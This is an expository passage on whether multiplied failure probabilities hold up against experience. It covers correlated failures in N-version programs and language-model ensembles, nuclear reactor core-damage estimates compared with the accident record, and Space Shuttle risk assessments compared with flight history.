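E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program, so multiplying the probabilities for two programs gives (E[θ])². The probability that both fail on the same input is higher than this by the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

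Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard and the rest are easy. No program fails on an easy input, but 10% of programs fail on any given hard one:

| | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two programs both fail, if independent | 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
| Two programs both fail, in fact | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives only a thousandth of the actual probability that both fail. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too. A majority vote among three such programs would fail on about one input in 36,000, and a single program would fail less than four times as often.

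The 27 programs showed the same pattern more weakly. A randomly chosen version failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs where another randomly chosen version had failed.

Adding versions can make up for some of the dependence between them. In a hypothetical case, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs and that at most 10% of programmers would write a program that fails on any given input. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion would then take 17 versions, compared with five if versions failed independently. But if most programmers would write a program that fails on a particular input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. The failure probability therefore can't fall below the frequency of such inputs, however many versions are used.

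These results are averages over all the pairs or groups of programs that a developer might end up with. Two particular programs could fail on different inputs and never fail together. Testing can identify such a pair only if the test is long enough to reveal any joint failures.

### Independence at very low failure rates

Testing is seldom long enough to reveal joint failures in the systems that need the lowest failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, a three-version system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours. In 100 years of testing, each version would fail about nine times, which is enough to estimate its failure rate. The expected number of joint failures would be only 0.09, so there is a 92% chance the testers would see none.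 They might well conclude that the versions fail independently, and would then underestimate the system's failure rate about 300-fold.

By the 3/r rule, a century without a joint failure would support only the claim that the joint failure rate is below about one in 290,000 hours. That is roughly a threefold improvement on a single version, whereas independence would imply an improvement by a factor of more than 30,000.

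An experiment can therefore refute or support independence at levels of reliability where joint failures are common enough to observe, as they were among the 27 programs. It cannot support independence for a system that is supposed to fail less than once in ten million hours, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to appear. Butler and Finelli did not think a more general model that allows for some dependence would solve this problem. Showing that the model holds for very reliable programs would require testing many multi-version systems for over 100,000 years each.

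The argument applies to statistical evidence from running the programs and does not rule out other grounds for believing that two systems fail independently. Engineers can point to separate power supplies, shielding and physical distance for hardware, although a single event can defeat even these, as the tsunami did when it disabled backup generators at Fukushima in 2011. Butler and Finelli found no comparable physical basis for assuming that programmers' reasoning is independent.

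### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

N-version programming stayed rare because it was expensive, but a language model can now write an extra version cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. The researchers gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test.

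On a million new random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems, and 81 pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

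Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group nearly always outvote it. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

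A broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covered 224 programming problems and 12 mostly older or smaller models. In it, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the share rose to 72%. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the request made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a little.

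### Joint errors in language models' answers

Developers also combine models for tasks other than writing programs, for example by taking a majority vote on a question or having one model check another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Such agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

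These percentages describe which wrong answer the models gave when both failed, not how often both failed, so they can't be used directly to correct a product of failure rates. They matter for voting because a shared wrong answer can win. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

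Other studies have counted joint failures directly. The researchers behind *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges provide as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

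independent ones.

Asking one model repeatedly does not solve the problem either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Each model's repeated answers scattered almost independently around their average, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the average was often wrong, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme cases.

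Knowing the correlation between every pair of models may not be enough to work out how often a whole group fails together. Suppose that three models are each wrong on half the questions, and that any two are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none, whereas full independence would make it an eighth.

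Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to some of the strongest then available. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. Voting can only choose an answer that at least one model gave, so it could not have raised accuracy above about 95%. Seventeen cases is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the gap, because correct answers to those problems would be marked wrong.

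### Multiplying the failure rates of several models

A bank might check every payment for fraud with three models that each miss one fraudulent payment in 100. Multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three miss the same fraudulent payment. The measurements above do not support that figure. Without evidence about joint failures, the bank can claim only that all three models miss at most one fraudulent payment in 100, because they cannot all fail more often than any one of them does.

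Benchmark questions are often harder than everyday ones. Easier inputs reduce joint failures, but they also make multiplying the models' failure rates a less accurate way to estimate how often the models fail together. If only one real input in 100 is as hard as the benchmark and the models handle the rest perfectly, each model's failure rate falls 100-fold. The rate at which two models fail together also falls 100-fold, but the product of their two rates falls 10,000-fold.

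The bank could instead count the frauds that all three models miss. To support a claim that they all miss the same fraud less than once in 10,000 frauds, it would need about 30,000 representative frauds with no joint miss. For the one-in-a-million figure, it would need about three million. If there were joint misses, the bank could use them to estimate the joint miss rate and look for what the missed frauds have in common.

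## Nuclear risk assessments and the accident record

Engineers have published predictions of reactor accidents for half a century, and reactors have now operated long enough to check those predictions against the record. The usual prediction is a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

### The 1975 prediction

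In one of the first nuclear risk assessments, a contractor in 1965 estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion per year, according to *WASH-1400*, a history from the US regulator (Bartel, 2016). The Atomic Energy Commission found this impossibly optimistic and attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, which were hard to estimate.

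Rasmussen's team did much better in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about 60 people three years. They analysed two plants, one for each type of water-cooled reactor then common in the United States. In one scenario, which closely resembles that of the invented plant described earlier, grid power fails 0.2 times a year, the backup cooling system then fails with probability 0.00015, and power stays off for more than an hour in 20% of cases. The product is six core melts per million reactor-years. Small pipe breaks contributed more, about 20 per million at the same plant. All the scenarios together gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

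The team admitted that nobody could prove the list of scenarios complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much. They judged the risk from tidal waves at coastal plants to be negligible. They also warned against applying their figure to reactors built later, which they expected to be safer.

Critics in Congress prompted a review of the study by seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They thought the study greatly understated its margins of error, partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff that anyone quoting the overall results should mention how hard it is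 to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience". It still supported wider use of PRA, for example to compare designs.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misled by their instruments turned off pumps that they needed. Rasmussen's team had studied a different manufacturer's design and had not listed this sequence, but they had found that small leaks were a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks that had worried most engineers. The American Nuclear Society credits such foresight with restoring the study's reputation. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, said that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

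### Eight accidents against one in 1.4 million

Manufacturers now publish much lower figures. Raju (2014, revised 2016) tested three of them in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR design at 7.08 per ten million reactor-years, or about one per 1.4 million. Westinghouse's figure for its AP1000 was about one per two million. Indian officials gave a figure of one per ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

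By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is a rate of one melt per 1,906 reactor-years.

His basic model gives every reactor the same constant core damage frequency, λ, and treats accidents as independent. The chance of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years then follows the Poisson formula:

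(λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

At Areva's figure, λT is about 0.011, so the model predicts about a hundredth of an accident where eight happened. Raju starts with a flat prior over λ and updates it on the eight accidents. When λ₀T is small, the posterior probability that the true frequency is no higher than a claimed value λ₀ is very nearly

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, this comes to 5 × 10⁻²⁴. The flat prior favours high frequencies, but that hardly matters, because even without a prior, the chance of eight or more accidents would be only about 5 × 10⁻²¹ if Areva's figure were correct.

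Raju then relaxed two assumptions. He counted Fukushima as one accident instead of three, and he let the accident frequency fall exponentially, by up to 50-fold over the whole record, as the industry gained experience.

| Accident frequency over time | Fukushima counted as | Probability that the true frequency is as low as the EPR claim |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | three accidents | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Constant | one accident | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
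| Falling | three accidents | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Falling | one accident | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Raju's tables wrongly date Three Mile Island to 1977 and, in one place, Chernobyl to 1984. Correcting the dates would slightly strengthen his conclusion, because later accidents leave less room for improvement.

Raju himself warns against taking the exact probabilities literally. He calls counting Fukushima once "incorrect", since all three reactors contributed to the total of reactor-years. That is a good reason to count three accidents when estimating the average accident rate. But counting Fukushima once is better for judging how surprising the record is, because the Poisson formula assumes independent accidents and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

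### Other counts and other predictions

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) reached a much milder conclusion from nearly the same operating record. Dezfuli, who works on safety at NASA, and his coauthors wanted to know how much to add to a calculated risk for scenarios that it omits. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, they found one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate of one in 20,000 predicted in 1975. Over the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents, the rate was ten times the prediction.

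The two papers count different things and test different predictions. Updating the record to 2026 makes it possible to separate the effects of these differences. A little over 400 reactors have run in most years since 2012, apparently without another core melt, so the total should now be about 21,000 reactor-years. The table gives the chance of seeing at least the observed number of accidents if each prediction were true of the average reactor. The first prediction is the US regulator's goal for calculated core damage frequencies.

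| Predicted frequency | Expected accidents | 3 or more (the famous three) | 6 or more (Raju's list, Fukushima once) | 8 or more (Raju's full list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1 | 35% | 2% | 1 in 670 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.05 | 9% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.021 | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 9 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

By the one-in-twenty convention, the record refutes the one-in-a-million figure on any of these counts. A single core melt would have been enough, since the chance of even one would be only 2% if that figure were right. The record also refutes the 1975 study's figure if six accidents are counted, but not if only three are. At the end of 2012, the probability of three or more accidents under that figure was 4%, just low enough to refute it, but the years since then without another accident have raised the probability to 9%.

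Neither count is obviously wrong. About 50 kilograms of fuel, a small part of a core, melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969. That was core damage, but hardly the kind of meltdown Rasmussen's team had in mind. Raju left out accidents at experimental reactors, which would have raised his total. Published estimates of the historical rate range from one serious meltdown in 1,300 reactor-years to one in 3,600, according to *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (The Ecologist, 2014).

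The comparison also depends on which reactors are counted. The 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors, whereas the Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt among the water-cooled plants. At the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. The estimate is consistent with the record of the plants it covered, but a few thousand reactor-years are too few to support it.

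Benjamin and colleagues also tried excluding accidents that the 1975 study had not modelled. They argued that Three Mile Island depended on poor control-room instruments and Chernobyl on operator errors outside the scope of existing analyses. That leaves only Fukushima, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. Excluding such accidents is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk an assessment omitted, but it would be a poor defence of the assessment, because it removes the accidents that the analysts failed to foresee. Even Fukushima is a doubtful example of a known risk, given what Rasmussen's team had concluded about tidal waves.

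### Counting by cost

A broader definition of an accident provides more data. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents since 1946 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The data covered mines, fuel factories and transport as well as power plants. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent until about the time of Chernobyl. The rate then levelled off, and by 2015 it was roughly one per 300 to 500 reactor-years.

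After 1980, the median loss among these costly accidents was also about 3.5 times smaller than before, but the most expensive accidents became relatively more common. In the distribution that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the later data, accidents above a given cost are less than four times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. Fukushima alone accounted for about 60% of all the damage in their data. Fewer accidents and smaller typical losses therefore do not show that the worst accidents have become less likely.

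*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared an earlier version of this database with the losses that PRA simulations predict. For accidents costing over a billion dollars, the predicted frequency was about a hundred times too low. Part of that gap may arise because the database covers several kinds of nuclear facility.

Statistical forecasts also need checking. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None appears to have happened in the more than eleven years since. Their model gives about a 45% chance of going that long without one, so the record is consistent with the forecast but provides almost no support for it.

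### Learning from near misses

Core melts are rare, but events that go part of the way to one are more common. In precursor analysis, engineers use a risk model to estimate the chance that each such event would have gone on to damage the core. They add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose 10,000 reactor-years produce 20 such events, each with a one-in-100 chance of becoming a core melt. The estimate is 0.2 core melts in 10,000 reactor-years, or one per 50,000 reactor-years. The US regulator set up a programme of this kind after the Lewis review.

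Rasmussen's team had already tried something similar after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The team had previously judged, without calculating, that fires were unlikely to cause a large release of radioactivity. They now worked out how close this one had come to melting the core. They estimated that such fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, or roughly 20% of the risk from all the other causes they had analysed. They considered this within their margin of error, but acknowledged that an analysis of one fire might not apply to others.

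Precursor analysis uses real events, which can reveal failures that no analyst put in a fault tree. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer as the one that melted down at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Davis-Besse operators closed off the leak in time, and engineers who studied the event had a chance to see the danger before the meltdown.

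In a precursor estimate, only the first part of each accident sequence comes from experience. The chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed comes from a model, which is subject to the same doubts about independence and human error. If the model understates that chance by a factor of ten, the precursor estimate will be ten times too low. Near misses can therefore refute an assumption about how often trouble starts, but they are weaker evidence about how often it ends in a meltdown.

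### Whether a new reactor belongs with the old ones

A manufacturer could accept all the evidence so far and still defend a figure of one in a million. Nobody is selling new reactors like those at Saint-Laurent or Chernobyl, and the Fukushima reactors dated from the 1970s. Engineers have changed designs and procedures after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues cite a presentation in which Jukka Laaksonen, an executive at the Russian reactor exporter Rusatom Overseas, listed some of these changes. Three Mile Island led to full control-room simulators and new emergency procedures for each plant. Fukushima encouraged designs that can remove heat for long periods without mains or generator power.

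A PRA can also account for details that an average over old plants hides. At one of the plants in the 1975 study, most of the largest predicted releases came from a scenario in which two valves between high-pressure and low-pressure pipes failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts estimated the frequency of this scenario at four in a million per year and calculated that testing the valves monthly would cut it about 20-fold. If a manufacturer makes many such improvements, its new reactor could be far safer than the average old plant.

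Raju's calculations with a falling accident rate do not rule out this defence, although he says they do. His model assigns the same accident frequency to every reactor operating at a given time, so it cannot represent a new design that is much safer than the older plants running beside it. His prior also limits the total improvement to 50-fold, while the EPR would have to be about 740 times safer than his historical average.

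The same problem affects his calculation for particular countries. As an example, he assumed that French reactors were twice as safe as those elsewhere, which gave a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ that the EPR met its claimed frequency for large radioactive releases. If he had assumed that they were 5,000 times as safe, the same formula would have given about 41%. The result depends almost entirely on how much safer the new reactor is, which is the point in dispute.

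### The record of the method

The best response to the manufacturer is that its estimate comes from a method that has been used before, even if the reactor is new. Earlier risk assessments are therefore another possible reference class. Their record is mixed. The 1975 study's estimate was too low by a factor of about three if three accidents are counted, and by more if more are counted.

An error that barely affected the 1975 estimate could make a modern one badly wrong. Rasmussen's team estimated that fires like the one at Browns Ferry would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. If analysts overlooked a scenario with that frequency, adding it would raise an estimate of one in 20,000 by a fifth, but it would raise an estimate of one in a million elevenfold. The lower the claimed frequency, the more complete the list of scenarios has to be, and even a small chance of a serious mistake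 can matter more than the calculated figure.

According to Wheatley and colleagues, PRA specialists have replied that many assessments were never meant to cover everything, since analysts often consider only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. An earthquake or flood does not refute such an assessment, but the assessment also does not give the total risk. This reply does little to defend the assessments of newer designs. Raju notes that Areva's figure for the EPR includes external hazards, and that Westinghouse considered floods, earthquakes and extreme winds.

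In aviation, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events would have been about one in 74,000. The 787 was a new design with its own analysis, and the estimate was still seriously wrong. Raju chose this single case because the prediction failed, so it does not show how often such predictions fail.

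The sociologist John Downer thinks the nuclear industry has avoided learning this lesson. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013) argues that experts and the public treat each accident as an exception, so that none counts against the calculations. Each explanation can be persuasive by itself, such as that Chernobyl had a different Soviet design or that Fukushima faced an extraordinary wave. But if every accident is treated as an exception, no accident record could refute the method. Downer accepts that an unlucky accident could follow a correct assessment, but he argues that it should still reduce confidence in the assessment, just as a thousand heads in a row should make people doubt a proof that the coin is fair.

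Raju gives an example of such explanations changing after an accident. In January 2011, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, stated that even a severe meltdown could not cause a major radiological disaster in any Western reactor design. The Fukushima accident happened two months later, in reactors of a Western design. The association at first defended its statement, then conceded that it "did not apply to all" such designs.

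None of this requires dishonesty. Downer suggests that recognising the ambiguity of complex technical claims is often more useful than alleging deception. His argument also doesn't show that every explanation is an excuse. Engineers can test a specific claim, such as that a design can cool itself without generators. To test the claim that an earlier accident was different, they need to know which difference matters and how much it is supposed to reduce the risk.

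Raju also sees evidence of doubt in the industry's behaviour. In India, foreign suppliers resisted a law that could have made them liable for accidents their equipment caused. The law capped compensation at about 25 billion rupees. At one accident in ten million reactor-years, the expected cost would be only 2,500 rupees per reactor per year. This suggests that suppliers did not rely on the published frequencies, but it is weak evidence about the true ones. Raju mentions that a future government might ignore the cap, and a company may refuse even a very unlikely loss if it could be ruinous.

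### One in a million today

An estimate of one core melt per million reactor-years is clearly wrong for the average reactor of the past. A new design that met this estimate would be about 140 times safer than the historical average if there have been three accidents, or about 380 times if there have been eight. Such an improvement may be possible, but the record of older reactors cannot show whether a manufacturer has achieved it.

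The new designs' own operating record is also too short to confirm their predicted meltdown rates. The EPRs and AP1000s now in service have run for fewer than 100 reactor-years in total. Even if they melted down once in 1,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of no meltdown so far would be over 90%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 report overstated the value of a similar record when it called some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown "significant". By the 3/r rule, that record showed only that the rate was below about one meltdown per 67 reactor-years.

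Supporting a core-melt probability of one in a million per reactor-year would take three million reactor-years without a core melt. It would take 400 reactors of the same design 7,500 years to accumulate that much operating experience.

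## Spacecraft risk assessments and the flight record

Risk estimates for spacecraft are easier to check than those for reactors because spacecraft fail more often. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights ended in disaster. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a solid rocket booster. Columbia broke up while returning from the 113th flight in February 2003, because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

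### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

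Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

If the managers had been right about the whole vehicle, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in 1.1 million. The loss of Challenger alone refuted their figure, which implied only a one in 4,000 chance of any loss in the first 25 flights. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39%, so the record is consistent with that estimate. The record is also consistent with a much higher risk, since at 1 in 35 the chance of two or fewer losses is 26%.

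The managers had reason to doubt their estimate before any accident. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such boosters, so even if each failed only once in 100 flights, booster failures alone would destroy a Shuttle on about 1 flight in 50. NASA officials replied that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

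Officials also pointed to the Shuttle's successful flights. By the 3/r rule, 24 flights without a loss give 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss is below about 1 in 8. Feynman added that the flights provided more evidence than the number of losses. If the chance of failure were 1 in 100,000, every flight should have gone perfectly. Instead there were malfunctions and near failures, including hot gas eroding O-rings on several flights, as would be expected if the chance were much higher.

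Officials nevertheless treated the erosion as reassuring. On one flight it had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the crack means there is no safety factor. NASA also predicted erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value.

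NASA had little formal risk analysis to set against the managers' optimism. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) traces this to the Apollo programme. An early assessment put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped numerical risk assessment because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". The estimate proved far too pessimistic for the spacecraft that flew. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so and returned safely. If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the probability of that record would be about one in ten million. Jones attributes Apollo's success to an intense effort on safety after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, so the early figure may have been reasonable for the programme as it stood when the assessment was made.

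### Reconstructing the Shuttle's risk

Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage of its history. Boyer's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2017) includes a chart that shows the same values and explains the method. The analysts began with the risk model of the final vehicle and undid the design changes one at a time, recalculating the risk at each step.

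The estimated chance of losing the vehicle and crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by the last flights. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents. Hamlin found that it fell little during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, to 1 in 17, and further changes brought it to 1 in 38. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%, to 1 in 21. It had fallen to 1 in 47 by the time of the Columbia accident, and the changes that followed reduced it to 1 in 73.

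Benjamin and colleagues reproduce this chart with the results of earlier risk assessments marked on it:

| Assessment | Estimated risk per flight | Retrospective estimate for the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins (early, undated) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| Weatherwax (early, undated) | 1 in 35 | about 1 in 10 |
| Limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | about 1 in 36 |
| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 1 in 38 to 1 in 21 |

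The chart dates the 1 in 131 estimate to 1985, almost certainly by mistake. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) places the first of these PRAs about a dozen years after the first launch in 1981, and after Challenger. NASA's *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle* appeared in 1995 and combined the separate risks into one model of losing the vehicle. The date matters because a 1985 assessment would have missed the danger to Challenger. The analysts of 1995 already knew about that danger, so of the causes of the two Shuttle losses, they could have missed only Columbia's.

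The flight record does not refute either of the later PRAs. The shuttle flew 47 times from early 1995 through the Columbia accident, with one loss. At an estimated risk of 1 in 131 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in those flights was 30%. The chance was 10% for the last 25 of them, from January 1998 on, using the estimate of 1 in 234. The two assessments look several times too optimistic only when compared with the retrospective estimates.

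Williams and colleagues label the retrospective curve "actual", but it is the output of a model. Its values imply between five and six losses over all 135 flights. If they were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would be about 7%, so the record does not quite refute the curve, but NASA would have been lucky to lose only two Shuttles. The figures also changed as the work went on. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report from seven months before Hamlin presented the paper, which put the risk on each of the first nine flights at 1 in 9. The Shuttle programme's manager told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time". Weatherwax's estimate and the record of solid rockets were both much closer to that figure than the managers' number was, although nobody could have known the exact risk.

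Agreement with the flight record can also be misleading. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They wrote that this "highly agrees with flight history", since two losses in 129 flights is about 1 in 65. But the analysts who built the model knew about both accidents. The model also described the improved Shuttle of 2009, while the record came mostly from earlier, more dangerous versions. In addition, two losses in 129 flights are compatible with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 360.

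Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others had contributed to that assessment, and its details were still changing. The 2006 version put the total risk at 1 in 67, with launch debris as the largest contributor. By 2009 NASA had reduced foam loss and given crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit, and debris had fallen to third place. A crack in a turbine wheel entered the top ten risks for the first time, because the analysts had found its earlier failure probabilities "unsubstantiated".

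### Unknown and underappreciated risks

NASA uses the term "unknown and underappreciated" risks for accident scenarios that a risk assessment omits or whose probability it greatly underestimates. Benjamin and colleagues argue that PRA is good at finding combinations of component failures but poor at finding odd interactions between parts of a system, such as foam from the tank hitting the wing. PRA can also leave out human mistakes. Williams and colleagues describe a Titan IV rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999, although no part had broken. Someone had entered a zero instead of a one in the exponent of a number in the flight software. The people checking the software did not understand it well enough to notice, and the tests used default values instead of those for the flight.

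To estimate how much such risks add, Benjamin and colleagues divided the total risk by the risk that a good PRA would have found at the time. For the Shuttle's first flight, the total risk, calculated in retrospect, was 1 in 12. To estimate what a PRA would have found, they assumed that neither accident had happened and gave debris and solid-motor failure the low probabilities that analysts assigned to them decades later (about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500). This lowered the total to 1 in 42, so the ratio was about 3.5. The ratio was about 5 by the 25th flight, when the total risk was 1 in 10 and the known risks came to about 1 in 50, and about 3 before the 87th flight.

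Unmanned rockets had failed often enough for Benjamin and colleagues to use the flight records directly. A new rocket's failure rate typically falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. They extended the slow later trend back to the first flight and treated it as the known risk, and everything above it as unknown or underappreciated risk. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, the fitted failure probability at the first flight was 72%, while the extended later trend gave 7.3%, a ratio of about 10. Atlas had a ratio of about 3. Delta's was about 1, which they explain by its origins in the Thor rocket. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, and Delta's designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

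They turned these ratios into margins to add to a calculated risk. A margin of 4 adds four times the calculated risk, so the total is five times as high. With that margin, a new spacecraft that must have a loss probability below 1 in 100 would need a PRA result below 1 in 500.

| Margin | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk that has levelled off | All four programmes after 125 flights |
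| About 1 | Little time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology, scaling-up or tight coupling | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Atlas |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | The Shuttle, had managers put safety first |
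| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; hierarchical management | The Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; technology well beyond existing knowledge; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; very hierarchical management | Molniya and Soyuz |

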